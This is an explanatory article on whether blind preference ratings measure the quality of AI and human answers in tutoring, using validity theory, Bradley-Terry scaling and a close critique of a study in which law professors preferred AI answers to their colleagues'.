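# Do preference ratings measure the quality of answers? Blind comparisons of AI and human responses in tutoring and assessment

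## What does a preference rating record, and what could quality mean?

A preference rating is a person's report of which answer they like better, or how much they like a single answer. AI developers collect thousands of these ratings, as do researchers studying whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can explain a subject as well as a teacher. In education, the raters are students, teachers or subject specialists. When they prefer the AI's answers, the public is usually told that those answers were better. How well the ratings support that claim depends on exactly what the raters were asked and on what "better" means for a text meant to teach.

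Suppose a twelve-year-old in Europe asks why winter is cold. One short, accurate answer is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and in winter Europe's half of the planet leans away from the Sun, so sunlight arrives at a lower angle and for fewer hours a day. Another answer takes two paragraphs. It praises the question, explains the tilt correctly, and then compares the Sun to a campfire, where leaning away makes you colder because you are farther from the fire. The comparison is wrong because the tilt changes the distance to the Sun by only a few thousand kilometres in 150 million, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

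A student asked which answer they like may well choose the campfire one, while an astronomer asked which is more accurate will choose the short one. A teacher deciding which to give a student has a harder choice, because a child who finishes the campfire answer and remembers the tilt may learn more than one who gives up on the short answer at the word "axis". These people need not disagree, since they are answering different questions. Reporting only that raters "preferred" an answer leaves out which question they answered.

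The same split appears in evaluations of AI tutors. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) compared LearnLM-Tutor, a Google model tuned for teaching, with the general model it was made from. Raters answered five questions about the same pairs and showed a statistically significant preference on every question except accuracy. In a separate test of quiz-style practice, generalists and teaching experts filled in different forms. Generalists scored helpfulness, ease of use, engagement, response length and whether the conversation reached its goal. Only the experts' form had an item for accuracy, so a factual error could affect a generalist's overall verdict only if the generalist happened to notice it.

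### Ways of recording a preference

The simplest rating format is a thumbs up or down. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, put both buttons beside automated comments on the English essays of 1,899 Japanese university students. The students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, and only 259 students rated any. Of those ratings, 92% were likes. That approval rate reflects only the students who chose to rate comments, and they had no second comment for comparison.

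On a rating scale, a judge gives each answer a number, often from one to five or one to seven. The scale captures degrees of liking, but one judge's four may be another's three. A pairwise comparison avoids that problem by putting two answers to the same question side by side. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign either an absolute value. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges chose a given source's answer. Researchers can also combine many choices into one strength score per source, most often with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. When several judges make many such choices to rank pieces of work, the procedure is called comparative judgement.

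The way a study handles ties can change its result considerably. Suppose judges see 100 pairs, choose A in 44, choose B in 16 and call the other 40 equal. A's win rate is 73% if ties are excluded and 64% if each tie counts as half a win. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will not know that judges saw no difference in 40 pairs. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) reports that experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups, excluding ties. A forced choice does not allow ties, so a judge who sees no difference must still pick one. If those picks tend to go to the longer or warmer text, a slight leaning is recorded as a series of wins. *LearnLM* (2024), an earlier evaluation by the same team, used a seven-point comparison that included "no preference". Its headline result is an average strength of preference, not a win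 rate.

With a rubric, by contrast, experts write criteria in advance and attach points to them, and judges score one answer at a time. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented or irrelevant material. Anyone can see afterwards where the points came from. But a rubric has no points for merits its writers did not foresee, and a judge's general impression can influence the marks on every criterion. Yang and colleagues remark that "each methodology is itself a definition of quality", so neither a rubric nor a preference can serve as a neutral check on the other.

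In a blind comparison, the organisers do not tell judges who or what wrote each answer, so a teacher cannot mark an answer down because it is labelled as a machine's, or up because it is labelled as a colleague's. Judges still see praise for the question, headings, great length and an even, confident tone, and they may like these features or use them to guess the author. Blinding also does not remove the effect of the order in which answers appear, so careful organisers shuffle them, as the LearnLM Team did in 2024.

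### What "better" can mean for an answer

At least six things can make an answer good, and they can come apart even in the winter example.

| Sense of quality | The question it raises about the winter answers | Who can check it while reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does distance from the Sun explain the cold? | Someone who already knows, or who stops to look it up |
| Completeness | Is the angle of the sunlight there? | Someone who knows what belongs in the answer |
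| Clarity | Can this child follow it? | The child, though a text can feel clear and still mislead |
| Fit to the learner | Does it suit a twelve-year-old and the point where this one got stuck? | The child in part, and a teacher who knows the child |
| Absence of harm | Will it plant an error or put the child off? | An expert, in part |
| Effect on learning | Can the child explain a new case next week? | Nobody |

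Correctness is often harder to judge than it seems. Jurenka and colleagues give the example of a quiz question about the largest city in Normandy. They say Le Havre is the largest city and Rouen the largest metropolitan area, so a tutor could reasonably treat "Rouen" as wrong, or as nearly right from a student who knows the region. In law, opposing answers can both be good, so Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked professors which answer they would rather give a student, with a separate flag for harmful answers.

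The right-hand column of the table matters most for interpreting preference studies. People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to check whether the reply is correct, and worse placed to notice what it leaves out. They can still judge how the text reads. Length, formatting, fluency and confident tone are surface features, which a writer can change without changing the content. Learners will rely on these features when choosing between answers because they have little else to judge by. An expert who reads closely enough can also take correctness and completeness into account.

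Measuring an answer's effect on learning takes a later test, because reading the answer closely can't reveal it. Ideally the test measures transfer, meaning success on a new problem after help with an earlier one. For example, a teacher could tell the child that the Earth is nearest to the Sun in January and ask why January is still cold in Europe. A child who accepted the campfire explanation won't be able to say why. Learning also makes completeness harder to use as a sign of quality, since good tutors often hold the solution back and lead the student towards it with hints and smaller steps, which teachers call scaffolding. On the page, such a reply can look less helpful than a complete answer.

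### The learner's choice and the expert's

User preference is the choice of the person asking or learning. Expert preference is the choice of someone trained in the subject or in teaching it. The LearnLM Team's 2025 study came close to measuring both on the same material. First, 189 educators played students, talked with two unnamed AI tutors in turn, and chose the conversation in which they had been better able to reach their learning goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first place. Then 206 educators and teaching experts judged the same conversations and chose the tutor that had better helped the student reach that goal. They put Gemini clearly first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but dismissed it as a tutor.

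The 2024 evaluation produced a similar gap. Expert reviewers preferred the LearnLM model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the people playing learners had no substantial preference in either comparison.

Google was testing its own models in both studies, and the "students" were teachers acting, which *LearnLM* calls an imperfect substitute. Just before making their comparison, the 2024 reviewers had also filled in a long questionnaire about good teaching, which may have drawn their attention to the qualities Google had trained for. Still, role-players and reviewers came from much the same profession. If educators choose differently when they play the student than when they review the conversation, nobody should report one group's choice as the other's.

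Coyne and colleagues studied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real students gave to automated comments. Four experienced English teachers scored a sample of the comments against a rubric, and the researchers compared the two measures. The teachers' scores averaged 4.12 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for comments they disliked, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0625). Coyne and colleagues infer that the two measures capture fundamentally different things. That inference is a bit strong, because with only about 45 dislikes in total, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

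Another of their results seems more telling, because a fault that was obvious to teachers made little difference to students' ratings. One of the three systems filled in fixed templates, and in a balanced sample only 28% of its comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% for the two systems that used a language model to write the comments. The teachers scored the template comments more than a point lower overall. Students who gave a thumbs up or down liked 90% of the template comments, and 93% and 95% of the comments from the other two systems.

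### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has dealt with this sort of problem for a century, and its two main terms apply directly here. Reliability is how consistent the results are when ratings are repeated or made by different judges. Validity is how well the evidence supports an interpretation of those results. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the standards of the American testing and psychology associations, which define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

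So no test is valid in itself. Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of a score's meaning, and he applied this to judgements and ratings as well as exams. The same teacher preferences can therefore be good evidence of what teachers like but poor evidence of what is accurate. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The objection is persuasive here because evidence that teachers really find an AI tutor's answers better would not by itself justify a school buying the tutor.

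Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when it picks up something unrelated to the quality in question. His example is a test of subject knowledge with such difficult wording that poor readers lose marks for their reading. A preference rating has the same problem if judges reward the campfire answer for its length. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure misses part of what matters, as it would if judges never checked the answer's claim about distance. A single choice can have both problems. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists evidence of each: preference ratings under-represent factual accuracy, and crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively worded text.

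High agreement among judges doesn't show that their ratings are free of irrelevant influences. Messick describes the irrelevant part as *reliable* variance, which means that it repeats. If every judge favors long answers, their ratings will agree closely. What counts as irrelevant is also debatable. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of some broader mathematical ability. Similarly, the campfire answer's friendliness is irrelevant to a claim about accuracy but arguably central to a claim about how well the answer suits a nervous child.

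### From one choice to a claim about learning

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned these ideas into a procedure in which researchers write out every inference between the score and the conclusion, find the assumption under each, and test the doubtful ones hardest. His example is an algebra test used to place students in calculus or a remedial course. This use makes sense only if calculus requires algebra, the test measures the algebra that calculus requires, and the pass mark is set correctly. It also depends on assumptions that people seldom state, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra. Kane complains that researchers gather whatever evidence is convenient. With preference ratings, collecting thousands of extra comparisons can make a win rate more precise without improving our knowledge of what it measures.

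For preference ratings, the argument runs through four statements:

1. This judge chose A.
2. Judges in general choose A.
3. A is the better answer.
4. Students given A do better.

A rating may not reliably record even the judge's own verdict. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, distinguish whether a judge applies the right standard from whether the procedure recovers the judge's own verdict. They had AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters, accept or reject the same 30 research proposals many times in shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, so its verdicts depended partly on the order.

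Kane uses "generalisation" for the step from one judge to judges in general, which requires evidence that ratings are reliable across judges, questions and days. Going from "judges choose A" to "A is better" requires a different kind of evidence, because more judges of the same kind may share the same blind spot. The most direct evidence comes from a criterion, an outside standard such as a checked answer or an exam mark. Criteria are hard to find where no answer key exists. Yang and colleagues note that a court's decision does not adequately measure the quality of a legal brief, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

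The last step extrapolates from what people think when they read an answer to what students can do afterwards. *LearnLM* acknowledges that it is unclear how well its rubric results translate into learning, although the principles behind the rubric have research support. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Learners found AI feedback clearer and more motivating than educators' feedback, reported less mental effort and were more satisfied with it, but they learned about the same amount from both.

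## What happened when law professors judged AI answers against their colleagues' answers?

In a study by Salinas and colleagues, sixteen professors of contract law read pairs of short answers without knowing who had written them. They chose an AI's answer over a fellow professor's about three-quarters of the time.

Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led the study, gave his contracts students an AI tutor in the autumn of 2024, but his team had to monitor every exchange and step in when the tutor was wrong. In the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, he explains that by the following summer he wanted to know whether newer models could tutor students without that supervision.

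### How the comparison worked

The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught from one contracts casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen took part, from fourteen US law schools. Each wrote eight questions of the kind students ask after class or in office hours, with a short model answer to each. The researchers picked forty of these questions, ten from each of four types. Some are about a particular case or statute, such as the facts of *Ever-Tite Roofing Corp. v. Green*. Others are about a doctrine, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Hypotheticals apply the law to an invented situation, such as one where someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. Policy questions are about the reasons for the law, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

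Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. They were asked to reply as they would in office hours, spend no more than three minutes writing, and do no research. Two Google systems answered all forty questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without reference material, while NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model, could draw on the casebook. Both were prompted to answer like a contracts professor in office hours, briefly, without bullet points and without sounding as if they had done research.

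The prompts also set a length of 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. Those figures came from the professors' model answers, the middle half of which ran from 50 to 108 words. This matched the lengths only loosely, because a quarter of the model answers must have been 50 words or shorter, while the AI's minimum was 50. If the professors wrote their competing answers in the same way, some judges will have compared a very short human answer with a longer AI one.

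Before the judging, the researchers standardized the formatting. Nyarko told Stanford Law School that they also deleted disclaimers in which a model described itself as an AI. They left in praise for the student's question because many professors had included it too.

The same sixteen professors then acted as judges. On a website, they saw a question with two answers side by side in random positions, neither written by the judge. They had to choose the one they would rather give to a student who asked the question in office hours or after a first-year class, and could not declare a tie. They were asked to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgement. They could also flag one or both answers as poor enough to hinder learning.

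In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers. That leaves little time for checking, although judges saw all the pairs for one question together and so saw many answers more than once. They made 2,918 choices, but some were between the two AI systems, so the headline win rate is based on fewer. No pair contained two human answers, so each professor's win rate measures only how their answers did against the AI answers.

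### What the judges chose

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors, average | Professors, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, AI against professor | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% | 2.96% to 51.15% |
| Harm rate | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

Together the two AI systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors, but the results varied widely by professor. One professor's answers won about 3% of the time, and another's won about half the time. Gemini beat every professor but one, and its difference from that one was not statistically significant. NotebookLM tied with one professor and beat the rest. On this measure, students of the best instructor would gain nothing by asking the AI instead.

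The judges varied much less than the writers. Each of the sixteen chose the AI's answer at least 56% of the time, so a few enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

Judges were instructed to go with a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss", on the reasoning that real coin tosses would average out near 50%. But if most judges slightly favored the AI's answers, their choices would not average out this way, so the AI may have won many of its comparisons by small margins.

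The harm flags suggest that some of the differences were larger than that, but the harm rate is easy to misread. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that professors flagged 3.5% of the AI-generated answers. Salinas and colleagues actually calculated the share of each answer's judges who had flagged it at least once, then averaged those shares over all the answers from the same source. A human rate of 12% could mean that about one judge in eight objected to every answer, or that every judge objected to about one answer in eight. It would be useful to know which, because an answer that every expert rejects is probably bad, while an objection from one expert in eight may be a matter of taste.

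The harm rates for individual professors are also imprecise, because each wrote only about ten answers and a few poor ones could produce a very high rate. At least one professor had a lower harm rate than either AI system. The button was labeled "Low Quality: Harms student learning", so some judges may have pressed it for answers that were weak but not harmful.

For Nyarko's original decision, I would give these flags more weight than the win rate. A tutor that wins most comparisons but badly misleads students in the rest would still need supervision. The flags are encouraging on this point, but they record only what professors expected to harm students, not observed harm.

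### Questions with and without a right answer

The AI's advantage hardly changed with the type of question. Gemini's win rate was lowest on hypotheticals, at 74.24%, and highest on questions about cases and statutes, at 77.17%. NotebookLM's lowest and highest rates, 72.69% and 76.80%, were on the same two types.

The researchers emphasize this because they chose law for its open questions. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga of Yale says that they wanted to know whether AI could meet the "latent professional standard" by which lawyers judge each other's arguments, and that it did. The paper supports this claim partly with an analysis of how often the judges agreed.

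The questions were less open than that description suggests, since the professors who wrote them labelled 24 of the 40 as having one clear answer or a narrow set of compatible ones. Salinas and colleagues call hypotheticals a paradigmatic example of tasks that don't depend on ground truth alone, yet eight of the ten hypotheticals in their supplement are labelled "clear answer". The policy questions fit the description much better, with only one of ten labelled clear. The AI did about as well on the policy questions as on the others, so its success was not confined to questions with a clear answer.

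For more than half of the questions, the answers could have been checked for correctness, but the paper reports no such check. Accuracy must have influenced the judges' choices, because they knew the subject and their instructions mentioned accuracy. But the win rates do not show how much it mattered relative to clarity or completeness, or how often a judge preferred an answer that contained a mistake.

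### Did the wording decide it?

To test whether the professors simply liked the way the AI writes, the authors scored every answer on seven features: length, organisation, signs of nuanced reasoning, "legal anchors" (wording that ties an answer to the law), confident tone, clarity and pedagogical support. They measured clarity with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for text with short words and short sentences. They measured pedagogical support by adding the rate of question marks to the rate of wording typical of scaffolding. All seven scores depend on vocabulary and sentence structure, not on what an answer means.

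For each pair, the researchers subtracted one answer's scores from the other's, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each difference shifted the odds of a judge choosing one answer over the other. Length was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.634. If two answers are otherwise equal on these features, one that is a standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) has about a 65% chance of being chosen. The chance is about 41% for an answer with one standard deviation more pedagogical support (−0.371) and about 43% for one that is a standard deviation more readable (−0.262). The other four features made no detectable difference.

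Law professors probably don't dislike clarity and good teaching, and the negative results have other possible explanations. Terms like "promissory estoppel" lower a reading-ease score even when a student needs them. Asking the student a question may be the best part of a live conversation, but it accomplishes little when the exchange ends with that written reply. Salinas and colleagues warn against interpreting any of these estimates as causal without strong assumptions.

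They then used the model to test whether wording could account for the AI's wins. For each contest between an AI and a professor, the model estimated the AI's probability of winning from the seven features alone. The researchers sorted the contests into ten groups by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each group with the AI's actual win rate. The two figures would match if the features explained everything, but the AI consistently won more often than predicted. The gap was widest in the group where the wording favoured the AI least.

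The authors infer from this that the remaining advantage plausibly comes from content. The test is evidence against the idea that judges were merely rewarding length, alone or together with the other six features, but it can't rule out an effect of style features that nobody measured.

Two replies about the race to Alcatraz might read, "Yes, because once the swimmers start, you can no longer revoke," and "No, because until the swimmers finish, you can still revoke." They are almost identical in length, readability and tone, but only the "yes" is right under the modern American rule. If judges prefer it, the model cannot predict that preference, which becomes part of the unexplained advantage. But the unexplained advantage also includes any preference for smoother transitions or for prose without the small slips people make when writing against the clock, as well as the effect of anything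 the seven scores measure badly. Question marks, for instance, are a crude guide to whether a reply sounds like good teaching.

The test can also err in the other direction by treating all length as wording, which takes away some credit that the AI may have earned. Nyarko told Stanford Law School that the AI answers often seemed more complete to him and covered edge cases and exceptions, while the professors went straight to the point. A sentence that states a real exception makes an answer both longer and better. Both errors affect the unexplained gap, so its size does not estimate how much content mattered. Separating the effects of wording and content would take an experiment that changes the wording while holding the content fixed. The authors suggest randomising answer styles in future work.

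### Was the human baseline fair?

The professors wrote quickly and mostly from memory, answering questions they hadn't chosen. When the researchers collected the model answers that they later used to set the length of the AI's answers, they suggested that the professors imagine having a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. With twenty minutes and the casebook, most professors would presumably have written better answers, perhaps including the exceptions that Nyarko noticed in the AI's answers.

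The authors reply that office hours work this way. A student who catches a professor after class gets a quick answer from memory, and the study was meant to test whether AI could answer the same sort of question. I think a hurried professor is the right comparison for that purpose, but it would not support a claim that AI understands contract law better than professors do.

The set-up still differs from office hours in an important way, because professors normally talk to students. In three minutes a professor can say around 400 words and notice when the student looks lost. The model answers averaged about 90 written words. Requiring written answers takes these advantages away from professors without putting a language model at a disadvantage.

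Access to the casebook doesn't seem to have helped NotebookLM, though it could have been another unfair advantage, since the instructions discouraged professors from looking anything up. NotebookLM won only about 40% of its contests against Gemini, which had no casebook, and only 42% even on questions that the casebook covers.

Salinas and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar questions had lowered the professors' results. Professors could mark an answer to show that they did not teach the subject or had needed to do research, and they marked 14 of their 153 answers. Excluding every comparison that involved those 14 answers left the results virtually unchanged.

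This is good evidence that gaps in what the professors taught do not explain the result, but it doesn't show whether haste does, because the professors wrote the other 139 answers under the same time limit. The check also excludes the few answers for which a professor had looked something up, and those may have been among the better ones. The researchers would have needed some answers written without the time limit to learn how much it lowered the quality of the professors' answers.

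Lack of effort seems a less likely explanation. The professors knew before writing their answers that the group would compare them blind with AI answers. They also appear to be co-authors of the paper. Its author list includes exactly sixteen law professors from fourteen schools other than Stanford, and the version Salinas and colleagues posted in the University of California's repository credits all of them with data curation. Nyarko recalls that many participants did not expect the AI to come close to the professors. Such participants had some reason to want the human answers to win.

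It is less clear whether the judges could recognise the AI's answers. None reported being able to, but Nyarko told Stanford Law School that he could not exclude it. If recognising some answers biased the judges against the AI, it won despite that bias. A bias in the AI's favour would be a bigger problem for the study, but the participants' low expectations make that less likely.

The sixteen professors who took part were about a quarter of the sixty invited. Among them, 38% teach at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of everyone invited. More of them have tenure (94% against 83%), and fewer are women (25% against 33%). These differences don't suggest that the group was unusually weak, although a school's rank is a poor guide to how well its professors explain things in office hours. Volunteers may still have unusual tastes, and the same people wrote the human answers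 and judged the comparisons. The authors acknowledge that the standard they found comes from this group, and that they can't tell how widely other professors share it. Nyarko expects similar results in other areas of law, but he mentions that the models did not perform as well in a study of intellectual property by his colleague Lisa Ouellette.

The age of the models, by contrast, probably makes the result conservative, because much stronger systems have appeared since the professors judged the answers in August 2025. The researchers used an AI judge to compare several newer systems, and it also placed them above the professors.

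### A single answer and a tutor

The judges saw one short reply to one well-formed question, a narrower test than the ABA Journal headline implies when it calls AI a "better tutor". *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the study, points out that a professor might ask a follow-up question, work out what had confused the student, or withhold a clean answer so that the student has to reason. A professor who taught that way could not have shown it in this study, and might have lost comparisons by trying.

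No students took part in the study, so it leaves open whether a first-year who read Gemini's answer about the swimming race would handle the next revoked offer any better than one who read a professor's. TaxProf Blog's *Law Professors Prefer AI Answers* (2026) calls it "another question" whether students will learn as well from the AI's answers. Salinas and colleagues likewise write that their results are not evidence about "richer tutoring interactions" or proof that students do better. They recommend randomised trials within real courses, and Nyarko says he would like to compare classes with and without AI tutors.

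## How do choices between pairs become a score, and what does agreement between judges show?

The 75% in the law study is a share of votes, which can compare only two sides at a time. To put several sources on one scale, researchers need a model of how a judge's choices depend on the quality the judge sees, and most still build on an idea from 1927.

### From choices to a scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone used people's inconsistency to measure how far apart two things seem to them. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days may not always prefer the same one, because how good each sample seems varies from day to day. If the judge prefers the first sample 99 times in 100, the two seem far apart to that judge, while 55 times in 100 means they seem close.

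In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, a judge's impressions of each sample follow a bell curve, and all the curves have the same width. The distance between two samples is then about 1.41 times the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of comparisons the preferred sample wins. For a share of 75%, that point is 0.67, so the samples are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim to have found anything physical.

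The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, has a simpler formula. It gives each source a strength, here a and b:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. If A wins 75% of the time, it wins three times for every win by B, so the odds are 3 to 1. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A win rate of 50% gives a difference of 0, and a win rate of 90% gives about 2.2.

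Suppose judges choose an AI tutor's answers over a teacher's in 75% of comparisons, and the teacher's over a textbook's in two-thirds. If the textbook's strength is 0, the teacher's is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and the AI tutor's is 1.1 higher, at 1.79. The formula predicts that the AI tutor will beat the textbook 86% of the time (odds of 6 to 1), even if no judge has compared them. If judges do compare them and the AI tutor wins only 70%, no set of strengths can match all three results, so the software picks the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable.

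This helps when sources have faced different opponents, as the law professors and the two AI systems had. Salinas and colleagues found that the model ranked Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. NotebookLM had beaten or tied with every professor, but the model also counts its contests with Gemini, most of which it lost.

### What the score leaves out

Strengths are relative, so adding 5 to all three in the example would not change any of the predictions. A source can therefore rank first with poor answers if the other sources' answers are worse. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly measure how well any answer satisfied the professors, and that the AI's answers might have been merely "good enough".

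The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties, which is a problem when judges are forced to choose. Suppose judges see a clear advantage for the AI in half of the pairs, and see no difference in the rest, so their votes on those split evenly. The AI wins 75% of the votes, the same score it would get if it were moderately better in every pair. Statisticians have extended the model to handle ties, but the extension is useful only if judges could record them.

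A single scale can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose one judge ranks the AI tutor first, the teacher second and the textbook third. A second judge ranks them teacher, textbook, AI tutor, and a third ranks them textbook, AI tutor, teacher. The AI tutor then beats the teacher, the teacher beats the textbook, and the textbook beats the AI tutor, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three the same strength, so it predicts an even split in every contest when the actual split is two to one.

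The law study shows a milder misfit. Gemini and NotebookLM did almost equally well against the professors, so a single scale built from those results would put Gemini's win rate against NotebookLM at about 52%. In direct comparisons, Gemini won about 60% of the time. Perhaps the professors noticed different things when both answers came from an AI, or some of the gap is chance.

Thurstone saw a related danger in moving from one judge to a group. He thought the step was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". If half the teachers on a panel love replies that end with a question and the other half hate them, such a reply will get a middling score that matches no teacher's opinion.

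The margin of error is another weak point, because the usual formulas assume that votes are independent. A thousand independent votes that split 75 to 25 have a margin of about 3 percentage points. But if ten judges cast a hundred votes each, and each judge always votes the same way, there are only ten independent pieces of evidence and the margin is closer to 27 points.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In the law study, sixteen people cast about 180 votes each and saw many of the same answers repeatedly. The published intervals around the win rates treat every vote as independent, so they are probably too narrow, although the researchers' analysis of wording did account for votes that shared a judge or a pair of answers. The AI's overall lead is well supported because every judge favoured it, but small differences between sources are less certain.

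AI judges have a similar problem. The order effect that Li and Ding found in Gemini's verdicts also appeared in the two other models they tested, where it extended back three verdicts. Li and Ding also show that when researchers average such verdicts to compare two groups of items, collecting more verdicts may not remove the resulting error.

### When the software chooses the pairs

A hundred essays make 4,950 possible pairs, far more than any panel of teachers will read. In *adaptive* comparative judgement, software uses the results so far to choose the next pair, typically two essays that seem close in quality. Studies that use this method have reported very high reliability. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 out of a possible 1 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

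Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, warned in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflates reliability figures. The usual coefficient is the share of the variance in essay scores that is not estimated error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.75. Anything that spreads the scores out without raising the estimated error therefore increases the coefficient, even if the essays are equally good.

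For example, suppose a judge compares eight identical essays by tossing a coin. After the first round, four essays have won and four have lost. The software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After three rounds, one essay has won every time and another has lost every time. Random pairing would produce similar records on average. With adaptive pairing, though, the top essay's later wins came against other winners, so the model counts them as victories over strong opponents and raises its score further. The lucky essays also rarely meet the unlucky ones, so few comparisons could bring their scores back together.

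Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, give the same reason, that the observations are not independent because the choice of pairs depends on earlier outcomes. Even supporters of the method have accepted the criticism. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* credits Bramley with identifying a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm.

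The coefficient is still useful. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 26 comparative-judgement assessments in which it closely matched the consistency between rankings produced separately by two halves of the judging panel. Comparing rankings this way is a good check on any reported reliability. The law study doesn't have the problem with adaptive pairing, because its organisers paired the answers at random.

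### One win rate, several levels of agreement

A 75% win rate for the AI can occur with very different levels of agreement between judges. Suppose each judge independently chooses the AI response with probability 0.75 on every pair. Two judges will both choose the AI response with probability 0.75² and both choose the human response with probability 0.25², so they will agree 62.5% of the time. If all the judges instead make the same choice on every pair, and choose the AI response in three-quarters of the pairs, they agree 100% of the time.

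Most real panels will fall between these extremes. If the AI gets 95% of the votes on half the pairs and 55% on the rest, its win rate is again 75%, but two judges agree about 70% of the time. Agreement rises above 62.5% because the judges favour the AI more strongly on the same pairs. Agreement above that level is therefore evidence that the judges respond to something in the particular answers, beyond a general leaning towards the AI.

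Salinas and colleagues calculated how often two judges chose the same answer, using the pairs of Gemini and professor answers that at least two judges had seen. Agreement averaged about 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for questions about cases and statutes, and 0.65 for hypotheticals and for doctrine. These figures were higher than a minimum calculated from the win rates. The researchers concluded that the professors shared a professional standard, even on questions without a settled answer.

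The conclusion depends on that minimum, and the formula in their supplement sets it too low. If p is the share of judges who chose Gemini for a given pair of answers, the minimum is |1 − 2p|, which is 0.5 when p is 0.75. But at that p, judges who share only a leaning towards the AI would agree 62.5% of the time, so they would normally exceed the minimum without any common standard.

A worse problem shows up with a panel of four, about the average number of votes per pair in the study. If all four judges choose the same answer, agreement and the minimum are both 1. If they split three to one, both are 0.5. If they split two to two, agreement is 0.33 and the minimum is 0. So agreement exceeds the minimum only when the panel is evenly divided. In general, the excess is twice the share of judge pairings that agree on the *less* popular answer, so it can't be a sign of consensus.

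A fairer benchmark is how often we would expect independent judges with the same overall leaning to agree. The comparison below uses Gemini's win rates, which ran from about 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on cases and statutes.

| Question type | Observed agreement | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Cases and statutes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hypotheticals | 0.65 | 0.62 |
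| Doctrine | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

On this comparison, judges agreed on policy questions much more than a shared leaning would produce. For the other question types, the difference is about 0.03 or less, which could easily be noise with ten questions of each type. The comparison is rough because the observed averages give more weight to pairs that more judges saw.

Another analysis in the supplement is better evidence that the judges' tastes were partly shared. For each judge, the researchers calculated every professor's strength from the *other* judges' votes. Then they checked whether the judge was more likely to choose a human answer if a stronger professor had written it. Judges generally were, which would not happen if their tastes were purely private. The pattern did not depend much on how well the judges' own answers had done.

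### A shared standard or a shared taste?

Even strong agreement would not show what the judges were agreeing about, because a shared preference for long answers could also produce it. That preference would also lead the professors to favour the same colleagues, the ones who write more. This is a realistic worry because length strongly predicted the professors' choices.

Salinas and colleagues regard the high agreement on the policy questions as a sign of professional judgement, since few of these questions have a fixed answer to check. But without a fixed answer, judges may also rely more on how thorough and fluent a reply seems. The agreement figures alone don't favour one explanation over the other.

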